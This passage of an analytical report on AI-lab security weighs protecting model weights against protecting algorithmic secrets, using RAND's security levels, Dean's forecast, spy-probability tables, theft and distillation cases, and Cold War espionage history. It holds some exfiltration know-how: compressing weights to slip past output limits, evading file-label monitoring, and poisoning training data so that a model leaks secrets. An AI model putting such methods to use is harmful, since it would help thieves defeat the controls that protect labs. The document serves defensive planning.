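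Cunningham and colleagues list figures that they think companies could safely publish, including the training compute of models since 2024, the division of research spending between people, experiments and running models, and the share of technical advances that AI systems produce. Comparing a single theft with a steady leak would also require knowing how long a company takes to adopt a method after learning of it. Companies could work this out from their own records of methods they copied from published papers.

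Companies have a reason not to publish the results of the recipe comparison, since a list of the methods that work best at large scale would be useful to spies. A government office such as CAISI could run the tests confidentially and release only the ratios.

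## How hard each is to protect

A steady leak of methods may reduce the leader's advantage by only a few months, but it is harder for a company to prevent than a theft of weights. In 2024 RAND studied how to protect weights, and in July 2026 it used much the same method to study secrets. Its researchers listed the routes a thief could take to the target, asked experts which attackers could manage each one, and worked out the defences a company would need at each of the five security levels. They listed 38 routes to the weights and 44 to the secrets. Most of the routes are the same, but some of the best defences for a file of weights do not protect ideas.

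### One large file in a few places

RAND considered five settings in which a company has to protect its weights: training the model, doing research on it, using it internally, serving it to customers over the internet, and letting another organisation run it on its own machines. In each setting, the company can list the computers that hold the weights. From level 2 upward, RAND wants only servers to hold them.

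From level 3 upwards, the company also restricts what its own staff can do with the weights. Staff use the model through a small, simple program that takes inputs and returns answers but makes copying the weights difficult. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests that the number matters less if the program is good enough.

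Weights are also slow to move. At level 4, RAND calls for a hardware limit on outgoing data, which a hacker who has taken over the software can't lift. Copying two terabytes of weights at 100 kilobytes a second would take about 231 days. That is longer than the present American lead, so a Chinese thief would finish with a model no better than China's own.

Setting the limit is harder in practice. A thief who compressed the weights from 16 bits each to four, losing some quality, would need only 58 days to get them out. The limit must also let through answers to customers. A service with 100 million users who each receive 5,000 tokens a day sends out 500 billion tokens daily, or about two terabytes of text. A company can therefore set a low limit on its research computers, but not on its whole service. The experts had a "heated debate" about output limits, which some considered extremely useful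 and compatible with normal work, and others considered ineffective and very disruptive.

They agreed much more about confidential computing, in which the chip keeps the weights encrypted even while it uses them. In 2024 they considered it the most promising next step, though not yet ready for everyday use.

None of this could protect against the most determined states. RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching level 5 for weights was "currently not possible". A company could keep an unused model on a completely isolated network, but not one that served customers. RAND thought level 5 would require new hardware, and probably help from the national security agencies.

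### What people know, write down and say

The study of algorithmic secrets began with a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten in person and ten in writing, and interviewed eight individually. The experts answered yes or no on whether each kind of attacker could use each route and whether the defences would work. The team converted the answers into scores from 1 to 5 and compared the two sets of scores to find levels at which the proposed defences were too weak or needlessly strong.

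Of the 44 routes, 38 come from the earlier study of weights. The six new ones are:

- drawing information out of staff in conversation
- former employees
- surveillance from outside the building
- surveillance from inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder at a screen
- tampering with training data so that a model later gives secrets away

Most of these would be of little direct use for stealing weights, since nobody can memorise or photograph a two-terabyte file, whereas a glimpse of a screen can be enough to learn a method.

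The experts worried most about human sources, including both recruited spies and employees who accidentally reveal too much at a conference or over dinner. They thought even an amateur could exploit several routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former staff, because these depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The company's own AI tools are a newer concern. A coding assistant that can read every team's files may reveal one team's secrets to an employee on another team who isn't allowed to see them.

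These findings are expert opinion, and the published report doesn't include the individual scores. Three participants specialised in human intelligence and only one in AI research, so the group knew more about how secrets leak than about which ones a rival could use. The workshop also took place 14 months before publication, a long time in a field where AI agents have since taken over much of the work. The main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact scores, though, because a company can't protect a method by guarding computers alone if an employee can explain it in a short conversation.

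Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make compartmentalisation their central defence. They illustrate it with an imaginary company whose training team has a recipe that saves a lot of computing power. Dr Chen, on the data team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop.

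At level 2, the training team's leader gives her a summary instead, because she doesn't need the rest. This relies on managers' judgement. At level 3, the recipe is in a code-named compartment, software blocks her access to it, and the company logs the transfer of the summary. Level 4 adds separate encryption keys for each compartment, approval by two people, and a hidden mark in her copy that would identify it if it leaked. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Two researchers prepare the summary, a security officer checks it, and staff carry it to her building on a storage device.

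Compartments limit what one spy or hacked account can expose and force a state that wants everything to break in several times, though they don't stop every theft.

### What levels 3, 4 and 5 ask of staff and buildings

The two scales use the same level numbers but have different requirements. The requirements in the last two columns of this table add to those for weights.

| Level | Weights | Secrets: staff | Secrets: buildings and equipment |
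|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Few people with access, copy-resistant programs, guarded or locked data centres, two independent layers of security | Background checks, software that looks for unusual behaviour, spot checks, a confidentiality agreement for each compartment | No personal devices for research, clear desks, screens hidden from windows |
| 4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers | Approval for foreign travel, disclosure of risky relationships, compulsory holidays, remote work only from approved places, searches on leaving | No Wi-Fi, soundproof rooms, shielding against radio signals, fingerprint or similar checks at the door |
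| 5 | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers | Government-style security clearance, one compartment per person, no remote work, possibly living on site | Separate buildings that meet the American standard for handling top-secret intelligence |

Level 3 resembles a careful defence contractor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies can probably begin work on it now. From level 4, the defences for secrets reach into employees' private lives in a way that those for weights mostly don't, since the employees carry the secrets home with them. (Compulsory holidays are there because a colleague who takes over the work may notice something wrong.)

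Some of the cybersecurity experts doubted that soundproofing and radio shielding for buildings were necessary or worth the money, while most of the experts from the intelligence world considered them essential against a state. Neither group can easily prove its case in public. Many national security specialists told RAND in 2024 that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. That is a reason to give the intelligence experts' view some extra weight, though outsiders cannot check it.

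Even with more money, companies can't reach levels 4 and 5 quickly, because secure buildings and clearances take years. RAND advises companies that may need these levels to start early, and Aschenbrenner makes the same argument for protecting secrets first.

### How little a thief of secrets has to carry

*AI 2027* relies on a separate report, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which defines security levels more strictly than RAND does. A company reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping an attacker of that level from stealing its best model within two months. For secrets, it must have a 95 percent chance of losing no more than 1 kilobyte of the month's most important 10 kilobytes of code or plain language.

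Ten kilobytes is about 1,700 words of English. The permitted loss is about 170 words, which takes a little over a minute to say aloud.

Dean says that a thief of secrets needs to move "around a million times" less data than a thief of weights, but the amounts Dean compares, 1 kilobyte and 2 terabytes a month, differ by a factor of about two billion. Stealing the weights would mean moving about 770 kilobytes every second for a month, roughly as much as a high-definition video stream, while stealing the secrets would take only one byte every 43 minutes. The correction strengthens Dean's argument, because no company could do any work under a data limit low enough to stop the theft of secrets.

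A numerical test is useful because RAND's "likely" and "plausibly" are open to interpretation. But kilobytes are a poor measure of value. A 170-word leak might name a general approach that a rival had already guessed, or give the result of an experiment that cost millions of dollars. The company would also have to rank its secrets by usefulness every month, and the ranked list would be worth stealing too.

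In April 2025, Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 for weights and thought Google might be at level 3. The main obstacle was that around 1,000 employees at the leading companies worked with the weights. In the forecast, American companies reach level 3 in 2026, mainly by restricting fast connections out of their data centres. They reach level 4 after China steals a model in early 2027. With a lot of government help, they take about 12 months to get from level 3 to level 5.

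Dean expected secrets to stay almost unprotected for longer than weights. Even a fairly amateur attempt to steal them might have succeeded in 2025, and through 2026 the companies seemed unlikely to stop an attacker with $1 million. In the forecast, the companies reach level 5 for secrets in 2028, only a few months after they do for weights.

That is surprisingly soon for something so much harder. The reason is that AI systems have replaced most of the researchers by then, so fewer people know the methods, and superhuman AI watches those who do. Automated research would make secrets more like weights, since more of the knowledge would be on guarded servers and less in people's heads. It would also make the overly helpful coding assistant a much bigger problem. If companies automate their research without strict limits on what each AI agent can read, one hacked agent could leak more than a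 dozen spies could steal.

### The chance of at least one spy

Dean's staff figures show why people are the hardest part. Dean counts employees who may see more than a tenth of the most useful recent information, because any one of them could fail the kilobyte test alone. Dean estimates that the leading American company has about 1,000 such employees in 2024 and 2,000 through 2026, falling to 200 in 2027 and about 100 by the end of that year as AI takes over the research. Dean assumes that 0.5 percent of them are "compromised" at the start, meaning that they pass secrets to the other side as spies or under pressure, and that the rate peaks at 1 percent in 2026. The starting rate roughly matches the rate of spies among the 1,000 most important people in the Manhattan Project.

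If a fraction p of employees is compromised and n people have access, the chance that at least one of them is a spy is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 200 people and p at 0.5 percent, the chance is about 63 percent.

| People with access | Chance of at least one spy at 0.5% | Chance at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 200 | 63% | 87% |
| 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 10 | 5% | 10% |

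To meet Dean's standard of a 95 percent chance of success, even a company with no other weakness would still have to limit its secrets to about ten people. If 100 people knew them, no more than about one employee in 2,000 could be a spy, a tenth of Dean's starting figure.

The formula assumes that each person is equally likely to be a spy and that whether one person is a spy is independent of whether another is. Neither assumption is quite true. If spies recruit their colleagues, they will be clustered. For the same average rate of spies, a company is then more likely to have none, but any leak will be worse. Vetting should lower the rate in a small group, but a state with only 100 people to choose from will put more effort into each, which raises it. Dean expects these two effects to roughly cancel out, but this is only a guess.

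Compartments improve the odds more than the forecast suggests. Dean writes that one spy among the 200 would make level 5 for secrets "almost impossible", but that holds only if each person can see a large part of the secrets. If the company splits its 200 people and its ten kilobytes equally between ten compartments, one spy can pass on only 1 kilobyte, which is within the test's limit. The company then fails only if there are spies in two or more compartments. On the same assumptions, this lowers the chance of failure from 63 percent to about 25 percent. With 100 people it drops to about 8 percent, close to Dean's target of 5 percent.

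This calculation leaves out hacking and assumes that researchers can do their jobs with a tenth of the information. A few people, such as the head of research, will always need to see more. But it does show that a company doesn't need to find every spy if it can limit each one to a small part of the information.

### Where the leading companies stand in 2026

The best available estimate puts the security of weights at level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a Substack essay from around May 2026, judges the leading companies "broadly equivalent" to that level, so they can probably stop criminals and most insiders but not a state's intelligence service. According to the essay, Anthropic had also introduced some measures closer to level 4. It allowed only approved programs to run, and it limited outgoing data through its network, although RAND recommends doing this through hardware.

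The rating is one writer's judgement, but the companies' own statements are no more ambitious. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. The company's policy at the time covered criminals, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and states that attack many targets at once, but not a state that singles out Anthropic. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a forum post from August 2025, noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were relying on their security to keep extremists from stealing dangerous models, and questioned their claims.

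The level 3 rating may also be too high. The essay that gives it cites several recent blunders at Anthropic as evidence of "a low baseline security posture", and RAND's level 2 is mostly about avoiding that kind of mistake. In general, AI companies probably guard their weights well but are careless with everything else.

Companies appear to protect their secrets at level 1 or 2. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many companies probably already have the measures for both levels or should want them. But in the story of Dr Chen they label level 1 "current best practice", and at that level any employee who can log in can read any team's work. The need-to-know rule begins at level 2. Anthropic limits who knows each of its compute multipliers, which suggests that it has reached level 2 for at least some secrets, and perhaps level 3 if software enforces the limits. The break-in at OpenAI last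 July, which reportedly reached internal code, doesn't suggest strong compartments there.

Anthropic omits some passages from the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections, but it gives the full version to every full-time employee. At Dean's lower rate, a document given to 1,000 employees has about a 99 percent chance of reaching a spy.

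Outside checks are also weak. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack independent audits. Under the April revision of Anthropic's (2023) policy, a trust that helps oversee the company can now ask for an outside review of its risk reports. The review could cover security, but the public might never see that part.

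AI is making attackers more capable faster than the scales allow for. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's latest risk report, offensive hacking drove more of the report's changes, including changes to the appendix on weight security, than any other subject. If a good model lets ten people do the work of a hundred, a criminal group could mount the kind of operation that RAND expected only from a state, and a company at level 3 would be less secure even if its defenses stayed the same.

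### Whether a company can keep secrets from a top state

Experts disagree about how well weights can be protected, although weights are easier to protect than algorithmic secrets. Some told RAND in 2024 that its level 3 measures would be enough against every attacker. Others said no system could ever seriously hinder a leading state's top operations. Dean's anonymous polls at AI security workshops showed strong agreement that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030.

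Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about protecting secrets. They set out a full list of measures for level 5, but they think completely isolating secrets may be infeasible. They also acknowledge that detecting an agent planted by a state remains difficult at level 4, and that security clearances are an imperfect answer at level 5.

Optimism about protecting algorithmic secrets makes sense if the goal is to delay a rival. If a company divides its secrets into ten compartments and spies get into one, the rival still has to work out the rest. Pessimists are right if the goal is to keep anything important from ever getting out, since Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its military guards, fenced sites and strict compartments.

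Repeated attempts make the standard harder to meet. If a company stops 95 percent of level 4 operations and faces ten of them, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will succeed. This matters more for weights than for secrets, because a single successful theft of weights gives the thief the whole model, whereas a leak of secrets that the company closes after a month exposes a month's worth of methods.

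Red-team tests, in which a company pays experts to attack it, would settle part of the argument. For weights, the result is clear, because the testers either get the file out or they don't. For secrets, a company could adapt Dean's test by sealing a list of the month's most important findings, letting the testers gather what they could within agreed legal limits, and then having its researchers score how much of the list the testers had recovered. If a small team regularly recovered half of the list, the company would be too far from level 5 for that level to be worth discussing.

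A test in which the attackers fail would prove much less. To show with reasonable confidence that attacks succeed less than 5 percent of the time, a company would have to withstand about 59 independent attempts in a row. For level 4 attackers, each attempt would cost up to $10 million, for a total of up to $590 million. A level 5 operation can cost a hundred times as much, so nobody will rehearse one 59 times. Claims about level 5 will therefore always depend on tests of separate parts and on experts' judgement.

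Detected leaks are the other source of evidence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that companies plant slightly altered versions of a secret, such as a training recipe with an unusual setting, and watch for them to appear elsewhere. If an altered recipe turned up in a Chinese company's published code, the company that planted it would know that it had a leak and roughly where. But finding nothing would not show that the secret was safe, since a careful rival could use a stolen method without publishing it. The most capable attackers usually go undetected for years, according to RAND, so a leak from 2026 may be discovered only after the method has lost its value.

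## What known thefts and leaks gave the taker

The public record of theft from AI companies is short, and most of the thieves seem to have gained little. It consists mainly of one engineer's conviction, one intrusion into a company's internal messages, a few leaks of code and weights, and several very large distillation campaigns. By early December 2026, no company or government had publicly reported that a state had stolen the weights of a leading model. The takers were clearly serious rivals only in the distillation campaigns, and people still dispute how much they gained.

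### Google's chip and data-centre designs

Linwei Ding's theft from Google is the best-documented case. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a San Francisco jury convicted him on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had copied more than 2,000 pages of secrets to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

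Most of this falls outside RAND's definition of algorithmic insights, which excludes chips. The coordinating software comes closer to fitting it, but the Justice Department mentions no model design or training recipe. The files would have been useful to somebody building an AI data centre who could also get the chips.

While still employed by Google, Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan. In November 2023 he told investors in Beijing that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a system like Google's. In one of his slides, The Wire China reported from the trial, he promised to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. Zhisuan had two full-time employees and one part-timer. Prosecutors said that the product in its demonstration video was Google's.

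Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the secrets to anyone. An expert witness paid by the defence found it "very implausible" that anybody could rebuild the system, or even parts of it, from the documents. Nothing in the public record of Zhisuan contradicts that opinion. Ding's time at Google got him a place in a start-up programme and some promising meetings, but no Chinese company is known to have trained a better model because of him.

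On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit China's government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. The trade-secret convictions stand. Chhabria said the evidence suggested only that Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). In September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, and Ding is appealing.

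People still cite the Ding case as proof of a Chinese state operation. Mahmood wrote in April that Ding had collaborated with Chinese intelligence officers. The Justice Department didn't say that in its announcement, and Chhabria found no sign at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. The prosecution proved that Ding had ambitions of his own and had stolen from his employer.

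### Messages, source code and new recruits

The best public example of a stolen conversation is from early 2023, when a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a *New York Times* report, says that executives told the staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. The executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

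If they were right, no state gained anything. But a company that doesn't call the FBI is poorly placed to find out who a hacker works for, or who later bought the material. The intrusion also came when OpenAI was well ahead of every Chinese competitor, so its staff's technical discussions could have been very valuable. Nobody has publicly traced anything from those discussions to a rival's model.

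The accidental release of Claude Code's source in March 2026 revealed no training method, but it may have made distilling Anthropic's models a little easier. Lohn told Congress's US-China commission that the code contained a subroutine for poisoning models trained to copy the product, and that Chinese readers "would not have missed" it. A company that knows about such a defence can try to filter out its effects.

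The gains from hiring are harder to assess, because researchers who change jobs can lawfully take some of their knowledge with them. Lohn lists recruitment among the ways China acquires AI expertise and says the government uses both rewards and coercion. Neither he nor anyone else gives a figure for what the recruits have contributed.

Ding's messages, which prosecutors showed the jury, give a rare inside view of this market. A recruiter introduced him to six Chinese companies in 2021 and early 2022, with little success. Meituan thought he had too little experience of developing graphics chips. Another company worried that Google's internal systems were so self-contained that its engineers "may not be well adapted" elsewhere. Rongshu, the start-up that finally made him its chief technology officer, offered about $14,000 a month. In August 2022 its chairman asked him to tell the software team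 about Google's internal library at a meeting the following week. Ding put it off until his return to China. When the chairman asked about confidentiality, Ding replied that once a person had left the job, the rules covered the documents but not the knowledge.

He overstated what the law allows, since a former employee can break it by disclosing a secret from memory, but he was fairly accurate about what an employer can enforce.

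### Leaked weights

The two best-known leaks of model weights involved people the developer had given access. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and somebody posted them publicly within about a week. Hobbyists were soon running the smaller versions on laptops. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model, built on Meta's Llama 2, and that an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

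Users of miqu got a good model for free, but competitors gained much less. No rival is known to have used miqu to catch up, and Mistral released a stronger model the next month. The episode is a small example of how quickly weights lose value when their owner keeps improving its models.

People found Miqu useful even though the largest of the leaked files stored each weight in about five bits instead of the usual 16. Compression like this would help a thief get past limits on outgoing data.

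Neither leak shows what would happen if a state took the best model in the world. Mahmood cites a report, based on interviews by the consultancy Gladstone AI, that insiders at American companies believe states regularly steal frontier weights, but he names no case. Insiders know how weak their employers' defences are, so their opinion deserves some attention, but weak defences don't establish that anyone has stolen the weights.

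### Distillation on an industrial scale

The evidence about copied outputs is much more detailed. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of sending Claude more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026).

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies |
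| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, control of a computer |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers who ran large networks of accounts. Anthropic attributed the campaigns to them using network addresses, payment patterns and other technical data, and says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

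OpenAI and Google made similar disclosures that month. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and had found ways around the company's access restrictions.

None of the three Chinese developers had publicly answered Anthropic when TechInformed covered the announcement. DeepSeek had denied a related charge in 2025, when it told the reviewers of its *Nature* paper on R1 that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims groundless in September 2026 and described distillation as a common practice that American companies use too.

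In July Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Outside researchers replied that the evidence was missing, and some pointed to technical innovations in Moonshot's Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). On 8 September American agencies named six Chinese companies, and Anthropic separately named seven. A news digest, ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), gives a second-hand figure of 151 million exchanges for one Alibaba operation, which would be about nine times the February total.

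### What the distillers gained

None of these numbers measures what the taker gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector. Just Security, which wants sanctions on the companies, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure that role.

As a rough estimate, if each of MiniMax's exchanges produced 2,000 tokens of useful text, the whole campaign produced 26 billion. DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 500 times as many. The campaign therefore could not have replaced pretraining, but it could have made a large difference to post-training, where developers use far less data.

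DeepSeek's paper on R1 shows how much a model can gain from training on a stronger model's answers. Its researchers trained an existing Chinese model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions, and it then scored 72.6 percent on a set of American competition mathematics problems. When they instead trained the same base model by reinforcement learning, so that it had to work out how to reason for itself, it scored only 47 percent. DeepSeek was copying its own model, which is legitimate, but the same method would work with somebody else's.

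MiniMax's campaign was 16 times as large as that set of examples, while DeepSeek's was less than a fifth as large as the set. The accusation against MiniMax is much more serious by volume alone, but DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers. A reliable grader is valuable because reinforcement learning depends on scoring a model's attempts, and a few well-chosen grades may help more than many ordinary replies.

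The experiment probably overstates what a leading Chinese laboratory gains, because R1 was far better than the small model that learned from it. A developer a few months behind the frontier has less to learn from a frontier model.

Mahmood has a different argument for a large effect. Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones since early 2025, and he thinks a regular cycle of distillation and release explains this better than independent innovation does. The steady delay is some evidence for this, but it could also arise if Chinese researchers studied each new American product and took a few months to work out how to match it. He also notes that an earlier DeepSeek model often identified itself as ChatGPT. ChatGPT's answers were common online by then, so a model could have picked up that habit from ordinary web pages.

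The strongest evidence that distillation helps is the companies' behaviour. MiniMax would hardly have redirected its traffic to the new Claude model within a day if it thought the model's answers were no more useful than the old one's. I guess that distillation saves the Chinese developers a few weeks or months on particular skills such as coding, but nobody has settled this by publishing a comparison of the same model trained with and without the copied data.

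### Why known cases undercount leaked methods

This record doesn't establish that spies mostly take outputs and seldom take methods, because some thefts are easier to detect than others. The victim's own servers log every question used in distillation, and copying a file may leave a record on the company's network, but a conversation in a restaurant leaves nothing that the company can search.

Even large transfers can go unnoticed. Ding uploaded around 14,000 pages, including the ones with trade secrets. He pasted text and screenshots into the notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. This removed the labels that Google's monitoring software looked for. In early December 2023 Google noticed 66 of his files. An investigator called him, had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and closed the case. Google found the rest only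 after somebody outside the company told it later that month about his presentation in Beijing.

Ding was careless enough to advertise. If he had only given Rongshu's engineers the talk their chairman wanted, and copied no files, Google would have had no record of the talk. The chairman's request became public only because investigators looking into the files obtained Ding's messages.

Suppose that companies eventually discover half of all large file thefts but only one in fifty leaks by word of mouth. If the public knows of five file thefts and one spoken leak, the best estimate of the true totals is ten file thefts and fifty spoken leaks. Spoken leaks would then look five times rarer than file thefts when they were really five times more common. These detection rates are invented, but the true rates must differ in the same direction.

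The known cases are also limited to those that someone disclosed. OpenAI's staff knew about the stolen messages for 15 months before the public did, and the public might never have found out if two people hadn't spoken to a reporter. A company that discovers distillation has less reason to keep quiet, because the news makes its model look worth copying and, in Anthropic's case, supports its argument for chip controls.

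The lack of a known theft of frontier weights is better evidence, because moving terabytes is easier to detect than talking, but it isn't conclusive. If each such theft had a 30 percent chance of becoming public by now, there would be a 70 percent chance that a single theft was still secret, but only about a 17 percent chance that five all were. The lack of known thefts is therefore much stronger evidence against the regular theft that Gladstone's interviewees suspect than against one or two successful thefts.

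Known cases probably also understate what a thief can gain, because the thieves who get caught tend to be the clumsy ones. An intelligence service that gave a stolen training method to a laboratory able to use it would probably do better than a man who had only a slide deck and three employees.

### What East Germany's spies gained

Researchers can avoid this bias by using the thief's records instead of the victim's. The economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson did this in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (*American Economic Review*, 2020). East Germany's foreign intelligence service logged the material its informants sent in, and the database survived the end of the state. The paper uses the entries from 1970 to 1989, which include many thefts that West German companies never discovered.

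They sorted the material by industry and compared how much each industry received with how its productivity later changed. They used total factor productivity, which is the output that an industry's quantities of labour and capital don't explain, and so a natural measure of know-how. If espionage worked, the productivity gap with West Germany should have narrowed most in the industries that received the most material.

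Espionage narrowed the productivity gap between East and West Germany, and the effect remained when Glitz and Meyersson allowed for other ways that technology could have crossed the border. In a 2017 version of the study, they estimated that the average gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage.

This gain was real but fairly modest for two decades of work by one of the most effective intelligence services in the world. East Germany was still far behind when it collapsed. Productivity figures from a planned economy are unreliable because officials set the prices, so the direction of the estimate matters more than its exact size.

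Two further results are more relevant to AI. Most of the benefit came from a small number of high-quality items, so the volume of stolen material is a poor measure of its value. The effect was also strongest in industries that were already close to West Germany's level, because a factory could use a missing detail only if it already knew most of how to make the product.

Glitz and Meyersson also argued, in a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article, that stealing held back East Germany's own research because it was so much cheaper. A country whose research has been held back this way also depends on its spies for later advances.

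### What Soviet spies gained

Soviet atomic espionage is the usual example of theft that changed the balance of power between states. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945, before its first test. The Soviet Union tested a close copy on 29 August 1949.

David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the standard history of the Soviet bomb project, concludes that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. The US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated in 1951 that it saved at least 18 months. Both estimates depend on judging how long the project would have taken without espionage, and the committee had little access to the Soviet side, but they agree fairly well.

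The full Soviet effort to build an atomic bomb began in August 1945 and took four years. If it would otherwise have taken five or six, the spies saved between a fifth and a third of the time. The same fraction of the present American lead in AI would be about five to nine weeks, which is within the one to three months calculated from effective compute for a steady leak of methods. I wouldn't put much weight on this agreement, because an atomic bomb is a fixed target and the leading AI companies keep advancing.

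The spies didn't save the Soviet Union more time because, for most of the four years between getting the design and having a bomb, it lacked uranium and plutonium. Fuchs's drawings helped its physicists avoid wrong turnings, but the country still had to find and mine the ore, build a reactor and then separate the plutonium. This is a strong precedent for the view that chips decide the AI race.

Those who think methods matter most can reply that Fuchs's espionage saved the Soviet bomb project one or two years, even though its main constraint was nuclear material. They can add that China has far more chips relative to the United States than the Soviet Union had plutonium in 1945.

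### Whether a written recipe is enough

Some people doubt that stolen methods help much, even when the thief has the necessary materials. They point to tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that people learn by practice and can't fully write down. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966, "we can know more than we can tell." Stolen documents would therefore give a thief only the part of the experts' knowledge that they could write down.

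The best-known evidence comes from the sociologist Harry Collins, who in the early 1970s studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. The laser's inventors had published the design, but none of the laboratories succeeded using written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one, and some laboratories with such contact still failed. The experts often didn't know which details mattered, so they could not have written them all down.

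Lohn likewise thinks that China has gained from stolen blueprints, but would gain more from the working experience behind them.

Both historical cases contradict the strong form of the argument, which holds that a recipe is nearly useless without the people who wrote it. East Germany's informants supplied mostly documents and samples, and productivity still improved. The Soviet physicists never had Fuchs working beside them, but their copy of the American bomb worked on the first attempt.

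A weaker form of the argument fits the evidence much better, which is that a recipe helps people who already have most of the skill by saving them time on work they must still do. This would explain why stolen information helped most in the East German industries nearest the technological frontier. The Soviet Union had excellent nuclear physicists, who checked the stolen results by experiment and calculation before relying on them. But the plutonium shortage makes it hard to say how much of the four years they spent learning the craft, so the Soviet case is a less clear test of the argument than the East German one.

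Several British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and came home knowing how to build a bomb, with practical experience of the work. Britain still took longer than the Soviet Union, deciding to build a bomb in January 1947 and testing one in October 1952. It spent much less on the project, which suggests that money and materials can matter more than either documents or skill.

This may apply only partly to AI. Training methods are partly software, and working code contains much of what a blueprint leaves out. A computer can run a stolen program as written, without the practice a machinist needs to learn the feel of a metal. But the program may depend on a particular company's chips, network and data, and the recruiter's message about Google's engineers suggests that Chinese employers know this problem well. Ding's files were an extreme case because many of them described chips that only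 Google designs. Their failure to produce anything is therefore weak evidence about how useful a stolen training recipe would be if it were written for the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies already use.

A large AI company also has knowledge that no single file contains, such as how to tell early that a training run is going wrong. Chinese laboratories have been acquiring that sort of skill by training their own large models. This puts them in much the same position as the East German industries closest to West Germany's level, which gained the most from stolen information.

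## What to protect first, and at what cost

Stolen knowledge seems to help most when the thief is already close behind, so American companies have reason to guard both their weights and their methods against China. They can't do everything at once. A company can change file permissions within days, but a data centre that keeps out an intelligence service takes years to build, and only a government can control chip exports. Different people also bear the costs of different measures, which may influence a company's choices as much as how well each measure works.

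### What each view puts first

| View | Do immediately | Begin now, finish in years | Who pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods first | Vet staff, divide knowledge into compartments | Secure buildings, government-style clearances | Researchers, who share less and wait longer |
| Weights first, once models do research | Give fewer staff access, limit outgoing data | Hardened data centres, new security hardware | The company and its investors |
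| Chips first | Enforce export controls, close fraudulent accounts | Chips that report their location | Chipmakers, and customers who lose access |

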